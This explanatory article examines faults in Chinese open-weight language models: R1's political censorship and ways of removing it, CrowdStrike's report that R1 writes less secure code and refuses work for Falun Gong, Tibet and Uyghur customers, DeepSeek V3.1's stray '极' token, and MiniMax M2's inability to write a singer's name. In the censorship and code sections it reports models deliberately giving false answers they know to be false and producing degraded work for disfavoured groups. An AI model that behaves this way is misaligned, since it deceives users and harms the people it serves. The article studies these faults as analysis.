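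The forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* and the comments below it offer several untested explanations. One is that retraining changed the weights by less than the gap between the values that the 8-bit format can store. In its simplest form, quantization rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

With a step of 0.01, quantization rounds a weight that retraining moved from 0.530 to 0.533 back to 0.530. If all the original weights were already at such steps, quantization would erase every change smaller than half a step and restore the censored model. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so converting the full R1 1776 back to that format could have this effect.

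This explanation is less convincing for the model that Rager and colleagues tested, because it descends from Llama 3.3 rather than from the full R1's weights. If the weights start at arbitrary points between steps, rounding erases a change of 0.003 in about seven out of ten weights and turns it into a full 0.01 in the rest, so the average change survives but with a lot of rounding noise. The post's own guess is that retraining produced a fragile way of answering, which the noise broke. One commenter suggested measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. Comparing those changes with the step size would be a good first test.

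Whatever the mechanism, the return of the refusals suggests that the retrained weights still contained much of what R1 needed to refuse. It does not show how DeepSeek put it there. Suppose $D$ is the hypothesis that DeepSeek trained the censorship deliberately, $A$ is the hypothesis that it arose by accident, and $E$ is the evidence that retraining worked. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

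$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(A)}$$

Training on 40,000 corrective examples would probably remove the censorship under either hypothesis. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, and the success of R1 1776 barely changes the odds.

### False answers from models that know better

A censored model may also give false information instead of refusing. Casademunt and colleagues studied this mainly in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They chose 90 questions that the model often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly. The questions covered 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and COVID.

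To score the answers, the researchers had an uncensored model respond to each question and turned its responses into a list of facts. They then counted how many of these facts Qwen stated correctly and how many it contradicted. Another model gave each answer an overall honesty score. Because the facts also came from a language model, any errors in its responses would count as true.

Three kinds of method worked best:

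- presenting the question as ordinary text to continue, without the chat template;
- showing the model earlier questions with truthful answers;
- fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty.

The team also tried removing the refusal direction from the model's activity, but this was not among the most effective methods, perhaps because telling a falsehood and refusing depend partly on different mechanisms. Fine-tuning the model for general honesty reduced political falsehoods, which also supports the point about R1 1776 that a repair can work without targeting whatever caused the fault.

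The team then applied the two methods that need no retraining to DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1), Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. All three started with honesty scores below 30%, and both methods raised the scores considerably. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that most of the methods reduced falsehoods, but does not claim that any eliminated them.

When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored model to judge whether its own answers were deceptive, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. So its false answers to these questions don't come from a lack of information. But the team deliberately chose questions that the model could sometimes answer, so the experiment can't show how often censored models lack the facts.

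### Deliberate training or accident

The distilled model R1-70B offers a clue to how training causes the censorship. It learned its political refusals when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs. Those outputs may have included censored political answers, or R1-70B may have picked up the refusals from answers on unrelated subjects.

A 2026 experiment makes the second possibility less likely. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, cgorlla describes how CTGT, a company that sells services based on studying the insides of models, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on finance problems. To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions about comparable Chinese and foreign subjects, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. On the core political pairs, V4 Flash's treatment of the two sides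 differed by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. The GPT-OSS models trained on its finance answers stayed within one point of the originals.

Earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data if it shares an origin with the model it trains. This means CTGT's result was not obvious, although several readers called it obvious because the finance data contained nothing about China. Llama and R1 have different origins, as do GPT-OSS and V4 Flash. DeepSeek's distillation data for R1-70B therefore probably contained censored political answers. CTGT used only 220 training prompts, so its result can't exclude a small effect in a much larger training run.

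This explains how the distilled models became censored, but not how R1 did. Comparisons between companies help a little. Casademunt and colleagues found censorship in models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax. GLM, MiMo and Kimi gave mostly honest answers, though Kimi showed some signs of censorship. All six families come from Chinese developers, who are subject to the same national rules and can collect much the same Chinese text, so the differences must come partly from the developers' own choices.

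Deliberate political training is the most plausible explanation for R1's censorship. The law gives DeepSeek a reason to do it, and the model's stock statements resemble answers learned from examples. R1 also skips its reasoning in political refusals but not in ordinary safety refusals. However, the examples could have come from V3 rather than from people at DeepSeek, and the empty reasoning may have been unintended. Cyberey and Evans note that R1 also went through a later stage of reinforcement learning for safety, which could have strengthened the refusals. Rager and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour was "purposefully baked in or learned by accident", and say that ruling out accidental generalization would require access to the training data.

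### Code for politically sensitive groups

The same uncertainty applies to another fault, in which R1 seems to write less secure programs for politically sensitive customers. The evidence comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (20 November 2025). CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such risks. It tested the full R1 without DeepSeek's app or API, which rules out their filters as the cause.

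CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and added phrases about the customer to the standing instructions. The phrases named a type of organization, a place or group, or both, and had nothing to do with the task. Without them, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, about 43% higher.

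That result alone is fairly weak evidence. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, giving 250 answers per combination of phrases. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, so a few gaps of this size would be likely even if the phrases had no effect. It reports significantly less secure code when prompts mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, and this political pattern is more persuasive than any single figure. However, CrowdStrike gives no rates for most combinations and does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

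A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human in 91% of 85 sampled cases. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see which group the code was for. If it could, the group's name might have affected its scores as well as R1's code. Having people or conventional security tools check the code with the names removed would settle this.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 wrote in its reasoning that helping the group might be against policies, decided to focus on the technical task, and produced a detailed plan, but then refused anyway. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". This differs from thought suppression because R1 reasons at length before it refuses, and its written plan does not reliably predict what it will do.

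CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. Instead, it suggests that political training gave the groups' names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. This would resemble "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. A third possibility is that the names appeared near poor code or text about hacking in R1's pretraining data.

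| Explanation | What outsiders could look for | What DeepSeek's records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The same exploitable flaws repeatedly, absent from the base model | Examples or rewards that favour insecure code for these groups |
| Side effect of political training | Poorer work of other kinds for the same groups, absent from the base model | Political training without such code examples, and a fault that appears after it |
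| Association in the data | A similar fault in the base model | Poor code or text about hacking near these names in the pretraining data |

One of CrowdStrike's examples is slight evidence against the weaknesses being intentional. R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet that left secret values exposed in the program, but the code was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. Someone planting a weakness would want the program to run, so the example looks more like generally poor work, which fits either of the other explanations.

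Running CrowdStrike's tasks on the 16-bit version of R1 1776 would show whether training the model to discuss these subjects also makes its code safer. If it did, it would be more plausible that the unsafe code is a side effect of DeepSeek's political training, although Perplexity's examples might also have weakened associations from pretraining. Researchers could help separate these two explanations by giving the base model partly written programs to complete, changing only the customer's name.

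## The stray Chinese character in DeepSeek-V3.1

Users found a fault in V3.1 that no company would want, whereas DeepSeek had an obvious reason to make R1 avoid political subjects. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, reported the model's release on 21 August 2025. A user testing it on programming tasks then wrote on Reddit that it sometimes put the Chinese character 极 in the middle of code. For example, V3.1 wrote "time.Se极" instead of "time.Second", the Go language's name for a duration of one second.

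The character means "extreme" and is part of many ordinary Chinese words. The Reddit user listed three tokens that appeared in the wrong places, and BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*, a summary of another site's article, gives the same numbers:

| Token number | Text | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 2577 | 极 | Simplified Chinese |
| 15075 | extreme | English |
| 16411 | 極 | Traditional Chinese |

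A single wrong character can stop a program from compiling. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that 极 often appeared in file paths when V3.1 edited an existing file. In a Hugging Face discussion of V3.1, DingzhenPearl asked whether others had noticed the "extreme" problem. Six people marked that they had the same question or complaint, and one replied.

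The fault may be older than V3.1. Reddit users also reported it in V3-0324 and R1-0528, the March and May 2025 updates of DeepSeek's two main models. *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, by alexchenyu, describes 极 appearing in English text when the prompt was longer than about 50,000 tokens and contained code or formatted text.

### Compression, hosting and number formats

The Reddit user was running a very heavily quantized copy of V3.1 and at first blamed the quantization. He then saw the same fault in a full-precision copy at a hosting company, so quantization is not necessary for the fault. It could still make the fault more frequent, because a small rounding error can put 极 ahead of a correct token that had only a slightly higher score.

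alexchenyu also used a compressed copy and suspected that compression or a mismatched tokenizer had turned another token, such as "_St", into 极. A mismatched tokenizer would make the same substitution every time, in short texts as well as long ones. alexchenyu had also tried tokenizer files from the same version as the model, without success. Running the uncompressed R1-0528 on the same prompts would show whether compression mattered there.

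According to BestHub, users first noticed the V3.1 fault on two hosting services, Volcano Engine and Chutes, then in Tencent's programming assistant CodeBuddy and on DeepSeek's own service. If only one company's copy had produced the character, that company's software would have been the most likely cause. Because the same unusual error appeared at several companies, including DeepSeek, a fault in the weights is much more likely.

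BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character “极”* reports that the fault was less frequent in DeepSeek's own playground, a web page for trying the model. This does not establish that the other hosts were running V3.1 incorrectly. BestHub gives no counts from the same prompts, and people may have used the services for different work. If each token has a small chance $\epsilon$ of being the stray character, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tokens is

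$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of being the character, it would appear in 0.5% of 500-token answers and 39% of 50,000-token programming sessions.

Sampling settings could have a similar effect. The ratio between the probabilities of 极 and the correct token $c$ is

$$\frac{p_{\text{极}}}{p_c} = \exp\left(\frac{(w_{\text{极}} - w_c)\cdot h}{T}\right)$$

If the score of 极 is 3 points below that of the correct token, then at a temperature of 1 the model picks 极 about once for every 20 times it picks the correct token. At 0.6, the ratio is about one to 148, so the same weights would produce the fault about one-seventh as often. One user on V3.1's Hugging Face page had to ask what temperature to use, so hosts may well have chosen different ones.

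BestHub also reports that once 极 had appeared, V3.1 used it more and more often. This is plausible because language models tend to repeat patterns in text they have already seen, and programming assistants send earlier code back to the model. Anyone comparing hosts should therefore count the sessions in which the character appears, since 20 copies in one session may all result from one mistake.

Hosts could also have misread the format in which DeepSeek stored the weights. V3.1's weights are 8-bit numbers, and the engine multiplies each block of them by a scale. DeepSeek told hosts to use a scale format called UE8M0, which allows only powers of two. But abcstar pointed out on Hugging Face that the scales in one part of V3.1's attention mechanism were not powers of two. If an engine rounded a scale of 1.4 down to 1, all the weights in that block would be 29% too small.

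That probably isn't the main cause here, though it could explain why a fault varies between hosts. DeepSeek acknowledges in the model card for the later V3.1-Terminus that the same part of the attention mechanism still does not follow the format, yet it says the stray characters became less common in that version. Running V3.1 with the exact scales and then with rounded ones would show whether rounding makes the stray characters more common.

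### Neighbouring token numbers

One popular explanation was that V3.1 confused 极 with the ellipsis "…" because their token numbers are consecutive (2577 and 2576). BestHub describes this as a possible "shortcut" that the model learned in training. However, token numbers are a poor guide to what a model might confuse because of how a tokenizer assigns them.

DeepSeek's tokenizer uses byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). It starts with single bytes, counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats the process until the vocabulary is large enough. Adjacent token numbers usually mean that the method created the two tokens one after the other, because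 the pairs it merged to make them were about equally common. They don't indicate whether the tokens have similar meanings or uses.

Inside the model, a token's number only selects its row in a table of vectors. To compare two rows, an investigator can calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_a,w_b)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Models normally start training with random vectors. The cosine between two random vectors with 7,000 entries is typically about 0.012 away from zero, whether their rows are adjacent or 100,000 places apart. Training can bring two tokens' vectors closer together if the tokens have similar uses, but having close token numbers has no effect.

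A programming error could make an engine read the row next to the correct one, but that would replace tokens throughout the text and produce nonsense from the first line. It also would not produce "time.Se极", because the missing letters are "cond", not an ellipsis.

Adjacent token numbers also explain only one of the three tokens on the Reddit user's list. The English word "extreme" and the traditional character 極 have numbers thousands away from 2576. All three tokens have the same meaning, which suggests that the model's internal state $h$ had moved in a direction that raised the scores of words for "extreme" in several languages. Anyone with the weights could test this by calculating the cosines between the three output vectors and comparing them with the cosine for 极 and the ellipsis. BestHub's articles don't report this calculation.

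### Multi-token prediction

Another suggestion was that other hosts had more trouble than DeepSeek because their software did not support multi-token prediction. With this technique, an extra module learns to predict the token after the next one, and training reduces its error together with the usual next-token error:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda L_{\text{after}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second prediction counts. DeepSeek presents the technique as a training objective in the abstract of its V3 report. Every copy of V3's weights therefore has the technique's effects, whatever software a host uses.

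A host can also use the extra module to speed up the finished model. The module drafts a token in advance, and the main model then checks the draft. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the module drafts token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the main model gives it. Under the standard rule, the engine accepts the draft with probability $\min(1,p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the draft, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the module made too improbable, in proportion to the shortfall. The probability that $x$ appears is then

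$$\min(p(x),q(x)) + \max(0,p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

The first term covers accepted drafts and the second covers replacements. They add up to the main model's probability. Suppose the main model gives 极 a probability of 0.3 after "time.Se" and the module gives it 0.1. Accepted drafts contribute 0.1, replacements contribute 0.2, and the character still appears 30% of the time. An engine can run the model without the module, as SGLang could with V3 before it supported multi-token prediction. This makes generation slower but doesn't add stray characters.

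A host could save time by accepting more of the module's drafts than the standard rule allows. If DeepSeek did this and the module rarely drafted 极, the looser rule would hide some of the main model's mistakes. This could explain a lower rate on DeepSeek's service, but the character would still come from the main model. Running the same weights with the module on and off would settle the question.

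### What a vocabulary reveals about training text

BestHub also suggests that DeepSeek failed to filter some abnormal text containing 极 from its training data. For this to explain the fault, the character would have to appear where it does not belong, such as in the middle of code, because any Chinese model needs 极 for ordinary words such as those for "positive", "extremely" and "North Pole".

Outsiders cannot read that data, but a tokenizer's vocabulary preserves traces of the text the developer built it from. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly" in Yi-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and suggests that someone had processed line breaks incorrectly. Programmers write a line break as "\n", so a program may have removed the backslash and joined the n to the next word. The mistake must have been common, because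 BPE only creates tokens for frequent sequences.

Zhang and colleagues used Chinese tokens in a similar way. They looked for tokens that stood for pornography, gambling advertisements and other junk, which they call polluted tokens. In the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models, 773 of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters, or 46.6%, were of this kind. To estimate how common such text was, the team fitted a curve that relates a token's number $i$ to its frequency:

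$$F(i)=e^{a}\,i^{b}$$

The exponent $b$ is negative because tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer. The team tested the method on mC4, a public collection of web text, and estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese content was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high but of the right order of magnitude.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-4o, whose training data is private. They estimated that pages related to a Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of its Chinese training text, based on the number of the token for her name. When they mixed that share of such pages into a public dataset and built a new tokenizer, the name received number 181,497, compared with 185,946 in OpenAI's vocabulary. This makes the estimate plausible, though they acknowledge that they could not check it against OpenAI's data.

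The method helps little with the character in V3.1, because it does not show how often 极 appeared in the wrong place. If frequency were exactly inversely proportional to token number, the simplified character 极 would have been about 6.4 times as common as its traditional form, 極, in the text behind DeepSeek's tokenizer. That is unsurprising if most of the Chinese text was in simplified characters.

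Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens with more than two Chinese characters in the vocabulary that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share, and found that only 17 of them, or 0.17%, were polluted. Several of the 17 are fairly innocent phrases, such as "play game" and "of video". The study did not cover 极, which is a single character. They also report that DeepSeek built its tokenizer from 24 gigabytes of text, far less than the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it pretrained V3. DeepSeek changed the tokenizer's training data to compress many languages efficiently, so that data may not resemble the pretraining text. Anything that DeepSeek added to the model's training data after it built the tokenizer would not affect the vocabulary.

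Polluted tokens also cause a different kind of fault from V3.1's unwanted 极. GPT-4o had trouble writing them when asked, correctly repeating only 54.2% of them compared with 96% of normal Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues think the polluted tokens appeared in its pretraining data but hardly ever in later training.

The same difference limits the use of a January 2025 catalogue of anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1. An anomalous token, or glitch token, makes a model behave strangely, often because the token was rare in the training data. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes the test, which asks the model to repeat a token and nothing else. V3 mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. A model can pass this test on 极 and still insert it into code, because the test only shows whether the model can write the token on request.

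The catalogue almost certainly leaves out 极. Its compiler removed tokens with non-standard characters, including Chinese ones, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698. The test also took place before DeepSeek released V3-0324, the earliest version in which Reddit users reported the stray character.

One observation does fit the explanation that the pretraining text was polluted. According to BestHub, the fault once appeared in Tencent's CodeBuddy as an advertisement containing 极. After writing 极, a model will continue with text that often followed it in training, and the advertisement could have come from junk web pages. Polluted text would explain what came after the character, but not why the model wrote it.

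### Training data with very long lists

Huang Zhewei, an AI researcher whose views BestHub summarizes, proposed a more specific cause. He had noticed that R1-0528 sometimes repeated itself at length and then ended its output with 极. He suspected that DeepSeek had failed to clean some of its pretraining data or supervised fine-tuning examples, and that these contained arrays (lists of values) with the phrase 极长, "extremely long". A model that wrote training answers for DeepSeek might have started a huge list, stopped partway and written that the rest was extremely long.

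Huang suggested that reinforcement learning then taught the model to use 极 as a signal to stop. This could happen without anyone intending it. A model that lists numbers until it reaches its length limit never answers, so it earns no reward. If it sometimes breaks off the list with 极 and then gives the correct answer, reinforcement learning will make that sequence more probable. The model could learn to use the character this way even though DeepSeek's files give it no special function.

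This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. A model that has learned to describe a list as extremely long may do so in another language or script, which could explain why "extreme" and 極 appear as well as 极. It would also explain why alexchenyu saw the fault with very long prompts. DeepSeek has reported training V3 on reasoning from R1, so the habit could have passed from one model to the next through generated text.

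Huang's account does not easily explain "time.Se极", where the model was in the middle of a short word and had no list to finish. The habit would have to have spread well beyond the situation where it was useful. BestHub's article reports the account second-hand, with no examples from the training data and no count of how often R1-0528 ended its repetitions this way. Many reasoning models get stuck in repetition, not just DeepSeek's.

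Outsiders could test part of the explanation without the training data. They could start V3.1's answer with a list of 10, 100 or 1,000 numbers and read the probability of 极 after each item, using varied text of the same length as a control. If the probability rose much faster in the lists, the link with long enumerations would be real. Repeating the test with "extreme" and the traditional form 極 would show whether all three tokens behave in the same way. These tests would not prove that faulty examples caused the behavior, since it could have arisen during reinforcement learning.

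### The Terminus release

The first remedies did not change the model's weights. BestHub describes a workaround that told the model to avoid a pattern of a space, a few tokens and then a placeholder or ellipsis, but it reports no test of whether this helped. An inference engine can also block the token 极 by setting its probability to zero. That is a reasonable precaution for someone who writes only English code, but it would damage Chinese text and could make other stray tokens, such as "extreme", more frequent. If 极 had a probability of 0.3, "extreme" 0.2 and the correct token 0.5, blocking 极 would raise "extreme" to 0.29 and the correct token to 0.71.

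DeepSeek released new weights in September 2025 under the name V3.1-Terminus. Its model card lists "occasional abnormal characters" among the problems users had reported and says the update reduces them. DeepSeek's Chinese release note uses the word 缓解 ("eased"). TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) likewise reports a reduction in rare character errors. DeepSeek did not claim to have eliminated the errors, and it gave no cause in the model card or the release note. It does not appear to have published one since, whereas MiniMax later explained the cause of a token fault in its M2 model.

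DeepSeek listed the abnormal characters under "language consistency", along with the mixing of Chinese and English. It may have treated the two as the same problem, or only grouped them under one heading. The difference matters for the repair because training that discourages Chinese characters in English answers would suppress 极 and 極 but give the model no reason to stop writing "extreme" in English code. A test of Terminus should therefore look for all three tokens.

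The evidence that the repair worked comes mainly from DeepSeek. The Cursor user who had complained about file paths wrote that Terminus fixed the bug, but this was only one report. Most of DeepSeek's published scores changed little or improved. Accuracy rose from 84.8 to 85.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 30.0 to 38.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, but it fell from 49.2 to 45.0 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. Discouraging mixed languages might have affected that score, but DeepSeek also changed the search agent's template and tools, so the drop can't be attributed to the character repair.

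The reduction in Terminus supports the view that the fault was in V3.1's weights. It does not show whether the fault began in pretraining or post-training, because later training can suppress an error from either stage. Comparing the published base models would be a better test. DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by training the original V3 base model on many more long documents, including 209 billion tokens in the phase that extended its context to 128,000 tokens. An investigator could give both base models the same unfinished code, without a chat template, and measure the probability of 极 after "time.Se" and at several hundred similar points.

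| Where 极 is unusually probable | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| In the original V3 base and V3.1-Base | Original pretraining |
| In V3.1-Base but not in the original base | Additional training on long documents |
| In V3.1 but in neither base model | Post-training |

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The reports about V3-0324 and R1-0528 are already evidence that the additional long documents aren't the sole cause, because both models came out before V3.1. A clear result for post-training would fit Huang's explanation, but faulty examples and a bad reward could produce the same probabilities. An outsider would next have to look at DeepSeek's post-training recipe. A user named Yi30 asked on V3.1's Hugging Face page whether DeepSeek planned to release it.

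## The name MiniMax M2 could not write

Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺) is a Chinese singer who leads the group Teens in Times, or TNT. In 2026, users of M2, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company MiniMax, noticed that the models could state his group and when he debuted, but could not write his name. They discussed the fault on Xiaohongshu, a social network, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. MiniMax investigated the fault and, unlike DeepSeek with its stray character, published an explanation. taibo.cn's *MiniMax responds with a lengthy article* (2026) dates the company's post to 9 May.

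### What users could test

In *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*, MiniMax credits users with comparing tokenizers and testing sampling settings. It calls their work rigorous but doesn't name them or give their results. Both kinds of test need only the published files, since MiniMax released M2's weights for people to run themselves.

M2's tokenizer splits the name into two tokens, the family name 马 (number 4143) and the given name 嘉祺 (number 190467). The second token is surprising because its two characters rarely occur together in ordinary text. A model whose tokenizer splits the given name can build it from 嘉 and 祺, which also appear in other words. M2 has tokens for the single characters too, but it learned the name from text in which the tokenizer had merged them. A researcher comparing the tokenizers would therefore suspect token 190467.

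Anyone with the weights can test whether a sampling cut-off removes the name by disabling the cut-off or reading the name's probability directly. The setting top_p = 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and drops the rest. MiniMax at first suspected that this setting excluded 嘉祺 because its probability was below 5%. But a token with a probability that low can still be kept. If one token has a probability of 90% and 嘉祺 comes next with 4%, the name stays in. MiniMax later reproduced the failure at a temperature of zero, so a different token must have scored higher than the name.

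The fault was also narrower than the complaint suggests. In MiniMax's tests, an unrepaired model answered correctly when the user's request already contained the name ("Please introduce Ma Jiaqi") but failed when asked who leads TNT. Having the word in the prompt did not always help. Asked to repeat 地税 ("land tax") three times, the model wrote 地利 ("advantage") three times. It also shortened 据介绍 ("according to reports") to 介绍 ("introduction"). These are harmless everyday words, so a deliberate block on certain names is unlikely to be the cause.

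### From the tokenizer to the training data

MiniMax first suspected that it had used different tokenizers at different stages. If the pretraining tokenizer had split 嘉祺 into two characters, the merged token would never have received any training, like the reserved tokens in Llama 3's base model. MiniMax checked this in three ways.

MiniMax first measured the length of the token's input vector, the row of numbers the model looks up when 嘉祺 appears in its input. Untrained tokens often have unusually short vectors, but this one had a normal length. It then searched for the tokens with the most similar input vectors. They included other celebrities' given names, such as 千玺 (Qianxi), and the single characters 嘉 and 祺, so the model had learned during pretraining what kind of word 嘉祺 was.

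The third check compared the base model with the finished one. MiniMax gave both the same text, which contained two answered questions about pop groups and an unanswered one about TNT's leader. The base model answered with Ma Jiaqi's name, but the finished model avoided it, which shows that post-training removed the model's ability to write the name.

MiniMax then searched its post-training data and found fewer than five samples that contained 嘉祺. This fits the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes post-training built largely around programming, web research, office documents and spreadsheets. A pop singer's name would seldom appear in such data. But the low count doesn't explain why the model could still read the name after it lost the ability to write it.

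### Why the model could read the name but not write it

M2 stores separate input and output vectors for each token. It uses the input vector to process the token in context and the output vector to score it as a possible next token. Training changes the two vectors under different conditions.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, give a formula for how training changes the output vectors. With the symbols used earlier, one step of basic gradient descent changes the output vector $w_i$ of token $i$ as follows:

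$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h - \eta\lambda w_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the token, $y_i$ is 1 if the token comes next and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. When 嘉祺 is the next token, the bracket is negative and the vector moves towards the internal state $h$, which raises the token's score in similar contexts. Everywhere else, the vector moves slightly away from $h$, in proportion to the probability the model gave the token.

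These small movements can add up. Suppose the model's internal states are similar at 100,000 positions in the training text, and it gives 嘉祺 a probability of 0.001 at each. Together, these positions push the vector away with a strength of 100, while five correct appearances pull it back with a strength of at most 5. Weight decay, the last term in the formula, shortens the vector without turning it, so it can't explain a change of direction.

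The input vector avoids this problem. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) explains that in a model with separate input and output tables, most input vectors are updated only when their token appears in the training batch. So few samples contained 嘉祺 that training could hardly change its input vector. MiniMax found that supervised fine-tuning left the input vectors almost unchanged, but the output vector for 嘉祺 was among those that changed most in the vocabulary.

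So when a user writes Ma Jiaqi's name, the network receives nearly the same signal as before post-training. When a user asks who leads TNT, the network probably still reaches an internal state that suits his name, but the output layer no longer gives 嘉祺 the highest score.

That account assumes that the layers in between still work. MiniMax inferred this because most of the model's other abilities had survived, but it reported no measurement. It could have tested the assumption by copying the base model's output vector for 嘉祺 into the finished model and changing nothing else. If the finished model then wrote the name, that would show the altered vector was responsible.

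Such a test matters because a damaged vector can be a plausible explanation for a fault without being the cause. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* examines a small model that failed to produce the marker for a tool call. The cause had to be something other than the marker's vector, because the vector's length was normal before further training repaired the model, and that training moved it slightly less than the vectors of 20 ordinary tokens. The vector had seemed a likely cause because ordinary web text would hardly have trained it.

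### How far the output vectors turned

MiniMax measured the drift with cosine similarity, the measure of direction introduced for the stray character, but compared each token's vector with its own earlier version. For example, if training changes the vector (4, 3) to (3, 4), the dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, a turn of about 16 degrees. A change to (0, 5) would give a cosine of 15/25 = 0.6, a turn of about 53 degrees.

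This change can greatly affect the answer. If the internal state is (0.8, 0.6), the original vector gives a score of 5 and the vector (0, 5) gives 3. Against a rival token with a score of 4, the first token's probability falls from 73% to 27% at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding would switch from always choosing the first token to always choosing its rival.

M2's vectors have 3,072 entries, but the calculation is the same. After standard fine-tuning, 9,805 of the 200,064 tokens, or 4.9%, had a cosine below 0.95. The lowest was 0.329. The damage was much more common among Japanese tokens:

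| Language | Tokens | Cosine below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8,787 | 29.7% |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 4.4% |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 3.9% |
| Russian | 3,928 | 3.7% |
| English and other Latin script | 133,798 | 3.5% |
| Korean | 3,919 | 3.3% |

MiniMax also looked at which tokens had moved furthest. Japanese expressions common on blogs made up more than 40% of them. Others were formatting commands from academic papers, words from Wikipedia's page templates, and Chinese spam phrases such as 无痛人流 ("painless abortion"). This material is common on web pages but rare in conversations with an assistant. The pattern supports MiniMax's explanation better than the count for 嘉祺 alone does, because it covers thousands of tokens that nobody had picked out in advance.

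The neighbours of 嘉祺 in the output layer had changed as well. In the base model they were mostly other people's names. After fine-tuning, some names remained, but they now shared the list with meaningless strings such as "flagathlete" and markers for tool calls and file editing. Lazić and colleagues offer a reason why neglected tokens might become neighbours. They prove that if tokens $i$ and $j$ never appear as correct answers, one training step limits the distance between their output vectors to

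$$\|w_j' - w_i'\| \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\|w_j - w_i\|$$

where $r$ is the greatest possible length of $h$ and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives either token. Once the model has learned to give both a very low probability, the factor falls below 1 and the vectors move closer together at every step. The meaningless strings fit this account. The closing marker for a tool call fits less well, since M2's training in using tools should have included it often.

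Google's Gemma 3 has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest conversational version, Lazić and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between the vectors of these tokens, compared with 0.09 for ordinary ones. The average was lower in larger versions, at 0.24 in the largest. The similarity also made the tokens hard to use. When the team fine-tuned the smallest version on logic puzzles, the model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and about 500 with letters or adjectives.

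### Repeating the whole vocabulary

MiniMax trained the model to write every token in its vocabulary, since adding a few conversations about Ma Jiaqi would have left the other tokens as they were. It shuffled the vocabulary, cut it into lists of about 8,000 tokens, and turned each list into a conversation in which the user asks the model to repeat the list and the model copies it exactly. One pass through the vocabulary takes about 25 conversations, so with some 500 conversations each token appeared at least 20 times in the correct answers.

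MiniMax mixed these conversations into its standard fine-tuning data and compared the resulting model with a baseline model trained on the standard data alone. With the extra data, the output vectors barely changed direction. No token had a cosine below 0.97, and the average was 0.9992, compared with 0.9837 for the baseline. The new model named Ma Jiaqi as TNT's leader, which the baseline could not do.

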